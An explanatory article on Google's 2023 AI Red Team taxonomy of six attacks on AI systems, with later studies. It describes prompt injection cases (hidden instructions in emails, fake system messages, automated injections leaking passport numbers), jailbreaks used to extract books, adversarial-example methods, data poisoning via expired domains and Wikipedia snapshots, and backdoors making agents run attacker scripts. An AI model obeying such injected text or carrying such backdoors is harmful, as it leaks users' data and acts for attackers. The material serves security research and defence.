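# Google AI Red Team's 2023 taxonomy of attacks on AI systems

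## The 2023 report and how Google chose the six attacks

*Why Red Teams Play a Central Role in Helping Organizations Secure AI Systems* (2023), by Daniel Fabian and Jacob Crisp, is a Google report about attacks on AI systems. Fabian was head of Google's red teams, the groups of hackers it employs to attack its own systems, and Crisp was its global head of strategic response. Google released the report at the Aspen Security Forum on 19 July 2023, according to Venables (2023), who was head of security at Google Cloud. The report centres on six kinds of attack that a specialised group, the AI Red Team, simulates against Google's products: prompt attacks, training data extraction, backdooring the model, adversarial examples, data poisoning and exfiltration.

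The attack names use some technical terms. A model is a program that learns its behaviour from examples, called training data, instead of following rules written by a programmer. It stores what it learns in its weights, a very large set of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Fine-tuning is a further, shorter round of training on a smaller set of data, which fits an existing model to one job, such as grading essays. A large language model takes in text, called the prompt, and produces text. In a finished product, the prompt usually mixes the developer's instructions with material from users or strangers, such as an email that the model has to classify.

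*AI red teaming tradecraft*, a set of slides by Brunner, Fabian and colleagues for the hacker conference DEF CON, sorts the six attacks into three pairs under the heading "Classic Risks with an ML Spin" (ML is machine learning). Data poisoning and backdooring are supply-chain risks. Poisoning changes the data a model learns from, while backdooring hides behaviour or malicious code in the model itself. Prompt attacks and adversarial examples arrive as untrusted input. A prompt attack contains instructions that the application's developers never intended the model to follow, and an adversarial example is an input altered so that the model misreads it. Training data extraction and exfiltration are leaks. Extraction gets a model to reproduce examples it learned from, while exfiltration takes the model itself, by copying its files or imitating its answers.

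### What Google means by red teaming

The term "red team" comes from American war games during the Cold War, in which a blue team playing the United States defended against a red team playing the Soviet Union. At Google, red teaming means acting out a whole attack, in which the team plays a particular adversary and tries to achieve that adversary's goal.

Fabian and Crisp distinguish red teaming from adversarial testing, which probes one part of a system for bad behaviour. In the DEF CON slides, an example of adversarial testing is prompting a model for toxic or biased text, while a red teaming scenario is a crime group running coordinated attacks to get past an automated abuse filter. They leave adversarial testing to the engineers who build each product and want red teaming to supplement it.

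Much of the field uses "red teaming" differently from Google. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) cites a definition of red teaming for language models in which participants interact with a model to uncover incorrect or harmful behaviour. Google would call that adversarial testing. The paper also reports that the field has no consensus on the scope or structure of AI red teaming, so it helps to check how each red team report uses the term before comparing two of them.

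In an August 2023 interview, Help Net Security's *Google's AI Red Team* (2023), Fabian described how an exercise runs. The team first writes a scenario that sets out who the attacker is, what they can do and what they want. It then works out ways to reach the attacker's goal, often chaining several attacks because one is rarely enough. Fabian would not discuss real exercises but gave a fictional example, in which Google's ordinary red team compromises an employee and gains access to internal systems, and the AI Red Team then uses that access to plant a backdoor in a model. Fabian, who led both teams, said they work together because few people can both break into systems and poison models.

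That pairing seems to have been unusual. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) draws on a review of 99 papers about AI red teams and 69 about conventional ones. No conventional team in those papers exploited an AI component, and no AI team reported stages such as scanning a system or exploiting its ordinary software.

Fabian and Crisp set the AI Red Team four goals:

- Assess what a simulated attack would do to users and products, and find ways to make them more resilient.
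- Probe new AI detection and prevention tools for ways around them.
- Use the results to help Google notice attacks earlier, and give the defending teams practice in responding.
- Make developers aware of the main risks, and argue for spending on security where the risk justifies it.

The team relies on two Google groups for information about real attackers: Mandiant, a security company that Google owns, and the Threat Analysis Group, which tracks government-backed hackers. It gets research on the latest attacks from Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory. In its post announcing the report, Google also lists the Trust & Safety staff who test products for abusive content as a source.

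### The selection rule

Fabian and Crisp call the six entries TTPs, a standard security term short for tactics, techniques and procedures. *Tactics Techniques and Procedures*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes the three by level of detail. A tactic is the broadest description of what an attacker does, a technique describes behaviour within a tactic in more detail, and a procedure is a highly detailed description of a technique. Google's list does not sort its entries by these levels.

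Google chose the six TTPs it considered "most relevant and realistic for real-world adversaries", based on threat intelligence (what security teams learn about actual attackers) and its experience from over a decade of building AI systems. Near the end of the report, Google adds a second condition, that the list covers attacks relevant to AI systems beyond those that a traditional red team already simulates.

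Because of this second condition, the list sets aside "run-of-the-mill" cyber threats, which Fabian and Crisp expect to make up most attacks on real AI systems. The list therefore doesn't show which attacks a company that uses AI is most likely to face. The boundary between ordinary attacks and the six is loose, since one of the two examples under exfiltration is a plain phishing attack on an engineer, followed by copying the model's files to another server.

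The report gives two examples of each class of attack, twelve in all. Most are invented, such as the student who slips a command into a grammar exercise, but a few rest on public evidence. The report links to an experiment that extracted personal details from a language model, research on poisoning data from the web, and news coverage of the leak of Meta's LLaMA model in March 2023. Readers can use these sources to confirm that the attacks work, or that the leak occurred.

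The report does not show why these six attacks are the "most relevant". It contains no scores, incident counts or exercise results, and it does not list candidates that Google considered and dropped. Membership inference, or working out whether a given record was in the training data, appears only as a step within training data extraction, although Sinha and colleagues count it as a separate risk.

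Fabian's interview with Help Net Security suggests that the team relied more on judgement than on threat intelligence. Fabian said threat intelligence was "still a bit scarce in this space", so the team added what it believed attackers might go after in future. This fits poorly with the report's claim that the team's sources help it shape exercises that closely resemble what threat intelligence teams see in the real world. Royal Hansen, a Google vice president for security, was more accurate in telling Venables that these were TTPs attackers are "likely to use", since the list is a forecast, though one made by people with unusually good access.

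What Microsoft released later suggests that Google could have published more without helping attackers much. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) reports over 80 operations covering more than 100 products by October 2024, and charts how the share of safety and security work changed from year to year. It also includes five case studies, each describing the attacker, method, weakness and harm. In one, a model that reads both text and images usually refused to produce illegal content when the team asked in text, but often complied when the team laid the instructions over a picture.

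### Attacks in the laboratory and attacks on products

Hundreds of research papers describe attacks on machine learning, but Fabian and Crisp give two reasons not to copy a list of attacks from them. First, researchers often work under laboratory conditions, and some of their attacks do not work against deployed systems. Second, an attack that is fairly harmless against a model on its own can be catastrophic when the model is part of a product with access to sensitive data. The AI Red Team therefore adapts published attacks to real Google products to see what damage they cause.

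Microsoft's experience supports the first reason. Many laboratory attacks compute gradients, using the model's internals to calculate the input most likely to mislead it. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that this takes a lot of computing power and typically needs full access to the model, which most commercial systems do not give. They found that basic techniques often worked as well or better. They also cite a study of 100 web pages that had evaded a machine-learning phishing detector, in which attackers used tricks such as cropping images and stretching logos.

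A test by Google's subsidiary Mandiant illustrates the second reason. Daniels and Muneer (2026), in *5 lessons from red teaming AI applications*, describe how Mandiant tested a bank's chatbot before its launch. The application sent the chat history back to the server in a form that the user could edit. Mandiant's team inserted fake "system" messages into that history, the model accepted them as genuine, and the team then made unauthorised changes to accounts. If the model had not been connected to the bank, the attack would only have produced some wrong text. Fabian and Rosenblatt (2026), in *How Google Does It*, make the point more strongly than the 2023 report did, saying that the vast majority of AI security issues appear only once a model is part of a product and able to act.

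### The link to the Secure AI Framework

The report was also a companion to a larger project. Google had launched its Secure AI Framework, or SAIF, in June 2023 as a general scheme for securing AI systems. It has six elements, here in shortened form:

1. Expand strong security foundations to AI, for instance by adapting defences against older kinds of injection attack.
2. Extend detection and response to AI, which includes monitoring what goes into and comes out of generative models.
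3. Automate defences, since attackers will probably use AI to increase their own reach.
4. Harmonise controls across platforms, so that every AI application gets the same protection.
5. Adapt controls and create faster feedback loops, by testing constantly and learning from incidents.
6. Put AI risks in the context of the surrounding business, with an end-to-end assessment of how the organisation will deploy AI.

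Fabian and Crisp name four AI-specific risks that SAIF is meant to address: stealing the model, poisoning the training data, injecting malicious input through prompt injection (the more common name for prompt attacks), and extracting confidential information from the training data. Each corresponds to one of the six attacks, and the other two attacks, backdoors and adversarial examples, have no counterpart on the list.

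Google's *Secure AI Framework Approach*, a guide to putting SAIF into practice, lists red team exercises as the first step for the framework's fifth element and a feedback loop as the last. If a red team finds a way to misuse a system, the organisation should use the finding to improve its defences in general as well as to fix that one fault. The guide defines an exercise more loosely than the July report does. Its definition has ethical hackers trying to exploit vulnerabilities, with no particular adversary or goal, which could also describe an ordinary penetration test.

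Fabian and Crisp call red teaming "only one tool in the SAIF toolbox". They want organisations to combine it with penetration testing, vulnerability management, quality assurance, security audits and a secure development process. These other methods are needed because a red team exercise, as they define it, traces one attacker's path to one goal and leaves faults off that path in place.

### The four lessons

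The report closes with lessons from the team's early exercises. The first is that a traditional red team is a good starting point, but attacks on AI systems quickly become complex and require people who know the technology. The second is that findings can be hard to act on, because some attacks "may not have simple fixes". Sinha and colleagues note that researchers have studied adversarial examples against image classifiers for over a decade with little progress, whereas a small code change often fixes a conventional security flaw. A few conventional flaws are also hard to fix, and defenders respond by blocking known exploits, making attacks harder and putting several layers of protection around the weak part.

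The third lesson, a more encouraging one, is that ordinary security controls, such as restricting who can reach a model and its data, greatly reduce the risk from many attacks. Fabian and Crisp single out data poisoning and backdoors. In one of their invented examples, developers protect an essay-grading model against prompt injection but forget to restrict access to the model itself, and a student fine-tunes it to give top marks to any essay containing the word "Serendipity". The fourth lesson is that defenders can detect many attacks on AI in the same way as traditional ones, but prompt attacks and problems with content may need several layers of defence, including checks on both the model's input and its output.

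These lessons are sensible, and the second has held up well, but the evidence for them is internal to Google. Fabian and Crisp write that exercises exposed potential weaknesses and helped the company anticipate some attacks that later appeared, but they don't name any of those attacks.

### The list in 2026

Google still lists the same six attacks. In their article of 17 March 2026, Fabian and Rosenblatt give them under the same names and in the original order, and add that the team refines the list as capabilities, threats and motives change. They now put more emphasis on prompt injection, which they describe as a much greater risk now that AI agents carry out long tasks, read sensitive data and take consequential actions.

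Fabian and Rosenblatt also describe real attacks on AI as rare so far, which would mean that the list still rests largely on expected attacks, as it did in 2023. That description soon became outdated. Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026), published in September, recounts numerous incidents from the same month as their article, all connected with a group Mandiant tracks as UNC6780. Among other methods, the group used prompt injection to manipulate AI coding assistants and security scanners built on language models.

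A second article from 2026, *The Evolving Role of the Red Team* (Fabian, 2026), is about attackers who *use* AI agents and does not update the taxonomy. Fabian expects ransomware groups to adopt agents sooner than highly targeted attackers, because speed and volume matter more to ransomware groups than precision. The article advises red teams to build their own attacking agent, one module at a time. In August, Fabian described concrete intelligence on such attackers as limited. By 16 November, the Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported that they were increasingly deploying autonomous multi-agent systems. The six attack names from 2023 were never meant to cover attackers' use of AI agents, which can harm even a hospital that runs no AI system itself.

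## Attacks made through the model's input: prompt attacks, adversarial examples and training data extraction

Three of the six attacks in Google's taxonomy require only the ability to send input to a trained model, and none of them changes the model's weights.

### Prompt attacks

Prompt attacks work because a language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the body of an email as a single sequence of tokens (words and parts of words). Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) write in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* that current models "do not perfectly distinguish" between instructions and data. They tried putting markers throughout the email and telling Gemini, Google's family of models, to distrust any instructions between them, but this stopped few attacks.

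In the example that Fabian and Crisp call "Angler's Luck", a webmail service asks a language model to label each incoming email as phishing or legitimate. A phisher who suspects this adds a paragraph telling any language model to label the email legitimate. The paragraph is in white text on a white background, so the recipient doesn't see it, but the model still receives it. If the model follows the instruction, the phishing email gets through. The phisher doesn't need to know how the filter works and loses nothing if the trick fails, so even an unreliable attack is worth trying.

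The red team's other example is a grammar checker for a school class. The developer's prompt shows the model several sentences marked correct or incorrect and ends with the student's sentence. If the student adds a command to answer "correct", the model may give that answer even if the grammar is wrong.

The attack on the grammar checker is a direct injection, because the person using the application supplies the malicious instruction. Angler's Luck is an indirect injection, because a stranger puts the instruction in material that the model processes for someone else. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres et al., 2023) introduced indirect injection five months before Google's report, which links to the paper. It listed emails to automated spam detectors as one way to deliver an injection. It also reported that hidden text, a trick Google later described, worked on a real product.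 Invisible instructions on a web page could influence Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, when a user had it open beside the page. UNC6780's attacks on AI security scanners in March 2026 were even more similar to Angler's Luck.

Fabian and Crisp do not mention jailbreaking, which means getting a model to break its safety rules, for instance by writing something its developer trained it to refuse. Shi and colleagues count it as a type of direct injection. They also explain that testing for jailbreaks is not enough, because a model that never produces harmful content could still follow an injected command that may look legitimate. For example, forwarding an email is harmless unless the email goes to the wrong person.

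### How well Gemini resists injection

Shi and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested indirect injection on models that can read and send emails or edit a calendar. Each test starts with an invented conversation that contains a private detail, such as a passport number. The user then asks for a summary of an email or a calendar invitation in which the attacker has planted instructions. The attack succeeds only if the model calls a function that emails the private detail to the attacker or writes it into the shared calendar event.

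The team generated the planted text with three automated methods:

- Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) rewrites the text in ordinary language, using only the model's responses as a guide.
- Actor-Critic uses one model to propose a text and another to suggest improvements, based on the estimated probability of success.
- Beam Search adds random tokens to the end of the text and keeps those that make success more likely.

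In every setting, at least one method succeeded against Gemini 2.0 without defences in more than 70% of test conversations, and creating a highly successful text cost less than $10. Google then trained Gemini 2.5 on attacks paired with safe responses, a technique called adversarial training. The researchers ran the three methods again, tuning the text against the new model. The table shows how often the best text from each method obtained a passport number.

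| Where the attacker planted the text | Method | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Email | TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email | Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email | Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar event | TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar event | Actor-Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar event | Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% |

The average of the six rates fell from 89% to 42%, but TAP's rate barely fell in the calendar test. This may be partly because Google had left the calendar function out of the adversarial training, although Beam Search failed completely in the same test. The researchers suspect that Gemini 2.5's greater general ability also helped the attacks written in ordinary language. They found that models better at following instructions are sometimes easier to attack.

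When the team reused 1,799 prompts with attacks tuned against Gemini 2.0, the success rate fell from 92% on that model to 18% on the new one. Real attackers can adjust their text to the model they are attacking, so the table is a better guide to the risk than this easier test.

The best result came from combining adversarial training with a warning, placed after the untrusted text, not to reveal private information. This cut TAP's success rate in the calendar test to 6.2%. However, the warning can interfere when users want a model to share private details with someone they trust, and a 6% success rate is still useful to an attacker who can email thousands of people. The tests covered the model without the other safeguards in Google's products, so success rates against those products may be lower. Shi and colleagues recommend several layers of defence and do not expect training to make a model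 immune.

### Adversarial examples

Fabian and Crisp define adversarial examples as inputs that produce a "deterministic, but highly unexpected output", such as a picture of a dog that a model labels a cat. This definition is too broad because it would also cover ordinary mistakes and successful prompt attacks. Their examples fit the narrower definition in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), which covers inputs with small changes chosen to increase the model's error the most. Audio can also be altered this way, so that a person hears one sentence and a transcription model outputs another.

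Goodfellow and colleagues introduced a quick way to make these changes, the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L)

- x is the original image, written as a list of pixel values, and x′ is the altered image.
- L is the loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's answer is.
- ∇L is the gradient of the loss, which gives, for each pixel, how quickly the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter.
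- sign keeps only the direction: +1 if brightening the pixel raises the loss and −1 if darkening it does.
- ε (epsilon) is the size of the change to each pixel.

The method changes every pixel by the same small amount, each in the direction that makes the model's answer worse.

A simple linear model shows why such small changes matter. Suppose it multiplies each of 10,000 pixel values by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results to get a score. Pixel values run from 0 for black to 1 for white. With ε = 0.02, about five brightness levels in a standard image file, each pixel can move the score by only 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002. But the attacker makes all 10,000 changes push the score the same way, so it moves by 2. If the model labels a photo "celebrity" for any score above 0, a photo that scored −1 now scores 1 and gets that label. Random noise of the same size would mostly cancel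 out and typically move the score by about 0.02.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave much like this linear model. That explanation is in doubt because *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that networks behave less linearly in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. The method works whether or not the explanation is correct.

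In Fabian and Crisp's first example, a website features photos of people its model recognises as celebrities. The attacker has an open-source version of the model, so they can calculate the gradient and add the resulting noise to a photo of themselves. To pass for a particular celebrity, they would change the pixels to reduce the loss measured against that celebrity's name.

The attacker in the second example wants to get forbidden photos past a social network's filter but has no copy of the filter. They make adversarial examples for a surrogate, a similar model they have, and try them on the filter until one gets through. This can work because adversarial examples often transfer from one model to another. Goodfellow and colleagues found in one test on handwritten digits that images made to fool one neural network also fooled a second 40.9% of the time.

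### Transfer attacks on current models

Adversarial examples also transfer to recent commercial models that take both images and text. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) altered 100 images so that a model would describe a different picture chosen by the attacker. They calculated the changes using eight openly available image models, guided by another open model, and never queried the commercial models while building the attack. No pixel value changed by more than 16/255, about three times the ε in the linear example. The attack succeeded on 93% of images with GPT-5, 81% with Gemini 3.5 Flash and 64% with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

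Those rates depend on a lenient test. An attack counted as a success if the description of the altered image scored 0.3 or more for similarity to a description of the attacker's chosen picture. The scoring was automatic, and human reviewers agreed with it in 93.7% of 300 samples. But only 10% to 19% of the descriptions matched all three keywords for the chosen picture. An attacker who needs a precise false description would often fail, though a much looser match can be enough for one who only wants a filter to miss what is in a photo.

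Newer models are still vulnerable to adversarial examples. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates of 60% on GPT-6 Astra, 61% on GPT-6.1 Sol and 97% on Claude Sonnet 5.5. Some results suggest improvement between generations. In *On Success and Simplicity* (2026), one transfer attack fooled the small models GPT-5 Nano and GPT-5 Mini 33% and 47% of the time, compared with about 69% for both of their GPT-4.1 equivalents.

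Adversarial training also helps here, but only partly. Goodfellow and colleagues used it to cut a digit-reading network's error rate on adversarial examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. When the trained network misclassified an example, its average confidence was still 81.4%, so a low confidence score would not have been a reliable sign of error. More than a decade later, Shi and colleagues describe an academic consensus that training alone cannot fully solve the problem.

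### Where the two classes overlap

Prompt attacks and adversarial examples usually cause different kinds of failure. In a prompt attack, the model interprets the input correctly but follows an instruction it should have ignored. An adversarial example typically contains no instruction and causes the model to misinterpret the input.

An image with hidden instructions can be hard to classify as either a prompt attack or an adversarial example. Greshake and colleagues built one and warned that models able to read images would open a new route for injection. If the image contains actual words, however faint, it is a prompt attack. This includes Microsoft's trick of laying instructions over a photo. But an attacker could also calculate pixel noise that contains no words and still makes the model act as if it had received a command. That would use the method of an adversarial example to produce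 the effect of a prompt attack.

Prompt attacks and adversarial examples also overlap in text. Beam Search, from the Gemini tests, adds random tokens that mean nothing to a person but make the model more likely to follow the attacker's instructions. Google's two terms therefore work best as names for techniques that one attack can combine. A red team that finds such an attack should record both techniques, since a filter that looks for readable instructions would miss the random tokens.

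### Training data extraction

Fabian and Crisp worry most about attackers recovering personal details and passwords word for word, so models trained on private data are the obvious targets.

Extraction depends on memorisation. A model has memorised a text if its weights store that text in some form, while extraction means getting the text out, as Cooper (2026) explains in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) estimate that Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, has memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but that only 12.3% of the book would be likely to come out word for word within 100,000 attempts.

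An attacker who does not know what the training data contained also needs a way to recognise it in the model's output. Membership inference does this, usually by measuring how confidently the model predicts each next token. High confidence alone is a poor sign, because models are also confident about repetitive text and counting from 1 to 100. A better sign is that the text is much more predictable to the model than to, for example, a smaller model or a file compression program.

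Fabian and Crisp's first example comes from *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), in which Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues combined these steps to attack GPT-2, an early OpenAI model trained on public web pages. They generated 200,000 samples with each of three methods and ranked them with six membership tests. They picked 1,800 candidates from the top of these rankings, searched for them online and had OpenAI check them against the training data. They confirmed 604 memorised examples, including contact details for 16 private individuals.

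The 2023 report overstates this result. Fabian and Crisp write that the researchers recovered the full name, address, email, phone and fax number of several people, "even though the data was only mentioned once". Carlini and colleagues describe recovering complete details for one person, and those details appeared in a few documents. Their most striking examples came from a single document, but a document can repeat the same text many times. Nine memorised random strings each appeared in just one document, between 10 and 311 times. In a separate test with web addresses from a single page, the largest GPT-2 model reproduced every address that appeared at least 33 times and none that appeared 17 times or fewer.

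*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) reports that researchers had confirmed extracting only about 0.00001% of GPT-2's training set, but argues that their attacks had extracted more than they could prove.

### Extracting books from commercial models

*Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reported much larger extractions. The researchers gave four commercial models the opening words of a book and repeatedly asked them to continue, counting only near-exact passages of at least 100 words. For the first Harry Potter book, they recovered 95.8% from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. Claude and GPT-4.1 refused at first, so the team had to jailbreak them, which shows that one attack in Google's taxonomy can enable another.

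These are the team's highest results for that book, and the settings differed between models, so the figures are not a fair ranking. Most of the experiments recovered 10% of a book or less. The team also chose mainly books that an open model had already memorised heavily. Famous books appear in many common training sets, so the results are weak evidence about whether an attacker could recover one private email.

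Fine-tuning may remove some of the protection that refusals provide. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports that GPT-4o, tested on 81 books, never reproduced more than 26 words in a row before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on other books, the models in the study reproduced some passages of hundreds of words. The evidence is much weaker for the study's headline claim that a model could reproduce up to 85–90% of a book. Cooper, a co-author of the study of commercial models, points out that this figure counts matches as short as five words, while the usual minimum is 50 tokens, or about 37 words. The prompts also contained detailed summaries of the passages, which could have revealed some of the wording.

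### Recalling a fact or guessing it

Short matches are also a problem in the report's second example. A language model trained on users' emails helps people finish their sentences. An attacker types that John Doe has been missing work and leaves the model to fill in why he could not come to the office. The model writes that he was interviewing for a new job. Fabian and Crisp treat this as a possible leak from John's emails, but a model that had never seen those emails could write the same thing, since a job interview is a common reason for missing work.

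Cooper and colleagues distinguish recall from guessing by comparing how a model completes text from its training data with how it completes similar text it cannot have seen. They gave OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public, the beginnings of Wikipedia passages. It reproduced the next 10 tokens exactly for 7.54% of passages from its training data and 1.84% of passages written too late to be included, so guessing could account for about a quarter of the apparent extractions. With 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, so a match of that length was much stronger evidence of recall.

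The detail about the job interview is shorter than either and easy to guess. A correct ten-digit phone number is also short, but it would be far more convincing evidence of a leak because the model would have almost no chance of guessing it. A lucky guess about the interview could still harm John if his employer believed it, but it would not show that the model had leaked his emails.

Fabian and Crisp blame the developers in this example for not using protections such as differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can affect the trained model. It typically does this by capping each record's influence during training and adding random noise. Someone who examines the model then learns very little about whether a particular record was in the training data.

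This protection slows training and usually makes the model less accurate, especially on rare material. It also requires deciding what counts as one record. An email service knows who wrote each message and can treat all of one person's emails as a single record, so the advice suits the autocomplete example well. It is harder to apply to a model trained on the open web, where, as Carlini and colleagues note, one person's contact details may appear on several pages, often with no label connecting them.

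## Attacks on the training data and the model itself: data poisoning, backdoors and exfiltration

Data poisoning, backdoors and exfiltration target the data a model learns from or the files that hold its weights. Some of these attacks require breaking into the company that builds the model, while others require only a cheap web domain, an account on a model-sharing site or a paid subscription.

### Data poisoning

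An attacker can poison training data without access to the developer's systems by publishing material on the web that the developer later collects. An attacker can also alter a dataset that the developer has already stored, but this requires a break-in, a malicious insider or a contractor who supplies the data.

Fabian and Crisp give an example of poisoning training data through the web. An attacker who wants a language model to speak well of a certain politician buys expired domains that used to host pages about the politician and replaces those pages with more flattering ones. Fabian and Crisp also cite *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) for the claim that an attacker needs to control only 0.01% of a dataset to poison a model.

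Carlini and colleagues mainly studied how an attacker could get material into a dataset. Publishers of large image datasets often release only a list of web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the images from the original sites. When a domain on the list expires, anyone can buy it and serve different images from the old addresses. LAION-400M lists about 400 million images, and 0.71% of them were on expired domains. An attacker could control 0.01% of the dataset, or 40,000 images, for $60 a year or less.

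The 0.01% in this study is the share of the data that $60 can buy. Carlini and colleagues rely on an earlier paper, *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021), for the claim that this share is enough to poison a model. That paper used datasets of 3 million and 15 million captioned images, and 0.01% of the smaller one is only 300 images. Both studies attacked models that match images with captions, whereas Google's example is about a language model trained on articles.

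Carlini and colleagues also ran a test in which poisoning far less than 0.01% of the data was enough. They trained a model on their own copy of LAION-400M after replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset. The attack made the model mislabel a chosen image 60% of the time. A similar attack made a safety filter classify a chosen image as unsafe more than 90% of the time.

To find out whether people still downloaded these datasets, the researchers bought six expired domains for each of ten datasets and logged the requests. They counted over 800 downloads in six months that they could have poisoned. They also searched two datasets for signs that someone had already used the attack and found none. As a defence, they proposed publishing a cryptographic hash, a kind of fingerprint, for each image, so that download tools can reject any file that has changed. However, this also rejects images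 with harmless changes, such as resizing.

A second attack poisons text from Wikipedia. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but developers train on snapshots, which Wikipedia takes twice a month by copying the articles in a predictable order. If an attacker edits an article just before it is copied, the snapshot keeps the edit even after a volunteer removes it from the live page. Wikipedia could prevent this by copying articles in random order or by waiting for volunteers to check recent edits.

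### How many documents it takes

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the number of poisoned documents matters much more than their share of the training data. If attackers had to poison a fixed percentage of the data, large models would be hard to poison because they train on so much of it. The team came mainly from the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre.

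The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), and gave the larger models proportionally more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text, each consisting of a snippet of ordinary text, a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. They wanted the models to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

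The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents but failed with 100. For the largest model, 250 documents made up about 420,000 of the 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016%. Google's figure of 0.01% would have been 26 million tokens. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn more from each example, which may make up for the extra clean data.

The result also held for fine-tuning, where the planted behaviour was more serious. The researchers fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests that included a trigger. The attack needed about the same number of poisoned examples when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

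The finding about 250 documents covers a narrow case. The backdoor made models produce gibberish, which is fairly harmless, and the team chose it partly because they could measure it without further training. They did not test whether it would survive post-training, the later rounds of training that turn a raw model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, continued training on clean data gradually weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. Anthropic also notes in its summary of the study that attackers' main difficulty is getting their material into the dataset at all. Someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could add more poisoned text by making that page longer.

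### Getting poison into the data and keeping it in the model

Comment sections are one possible way in. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chance that a comment would reach a training set, without posting anything on real sites. They took 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use, and replaced existing comments with their own in a local copy. Their estimate has three parts:

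- 3.4% of the pages had comments.
- 71.9% of the inserted comments survived when software extracted the text from the page.
- 5.5% of those then survived the filters that remove junk and low-quality text.

Multiplying these gives about 0.13%, so an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the dataset would have to try about 190,000 pages. Most of those pages have no comments, so an attacker who skipped them would need to post only about 6,300 comments, if every site accepted them.

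But 250 comments would probably not be enough to plant the gibberish backdoor. Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, while the comments averaged fewer than 40 words. Some developers also use a model to rewrite web text before training on it, and Graf and colleagues found that this removes gibberish. About two-thirds of false or slanted claims survived rewriting, so this attack is better suited to planting opinions.

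Graf and colleagues also tested that kind of poisoning, in an experiment close to Google's example of the politician. They trained small models on data in which 0.1% of the tokens favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. The largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, then preferred the favoured company 19 percentage points more often. After fine-tuning on clean conversations, only 2.6 points of that increase remained. The smallest model kept 7.4 points of its 18.6-point increase, so the effect faded more in larger models.

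Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found the opposite trend with a much more dangerous behaviour. They tried to train an AI agent to download and run an attacker's script whenever it encountered a file path containing "anthropic". The poisoned documents looked like ordinary technical writing, such as notes on a software update, and presented the attacker's command as the normal one for such paths. These documents made up 0.1% of the training data, and all the post-training data was clean.

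The researchers gave each finished agent 32 tries at every request that mentioned such a path. The model with 4 billion parameters issued the malicious command at least once for 92.7% of these requests, compared with 51.9% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 13.1% for the 0.6-billion-parameter model. Without a trigger, the models almost never issued the command. The two studies differ in the behaviour they planted, the poisoned text and the post-training, so it is hard to tell why larger models were more vulnerable in one study and less vulnerable in the other.

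The attack on agents also needed far more than 250 documents. Hu and colleagues used around 500,000, which made up 0.1% of the data. They tried smaller amounts only with a less effective trigger, a string of rare characters. That attack succeeded on 1.4% of requests with 2,500 documents, compared with 20% at the full amount. Each success rate comes from a single training run, but the results suggest that the figure of 250 that Souly and colleagues found for gibberish does not apply to every behaviour.

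Hu and colleagues doubt that filters can reliably catch poisoned text that reads like normal documentation. They recommend checking an agent's commands before they run, since even a perfectly hidden backdoor can't do harm unless the agent issues the harmful command.

### Backdoors in the weights and code in the file

Fabian and Crisp use "backdooring the model" for two different attacks. In one, the attacker changes the weights so that a trigger controls the model's output. For example, an abuse detector might answer "SAFE" whenever a message contains a certain token. The attacker must be able to change the developer's copy of the model or publish an altered copy that other people download.

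In the other attack, the model file contains malicious code that runs on the computer of anyone who loads it. The attacker needs only a place to upload the file and a victim who tries it. Fabian and Crisp's example is a model on GitHub, a site for sharing software, that supposedly rates the photos on a user's hard drive by how attractive they are. The model might rate the photos well while the hidden code installs malware.

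Model files in some formats can run code. Pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects, stores a list of instructions for rebuilding the model, and Python carries them out when it loads the file. As Kellas, Li and colleagues explain in *PickleBall* (2025), those instructions can call almost any Python function. A malicious file can therefore call one that passes commands to the operating system.

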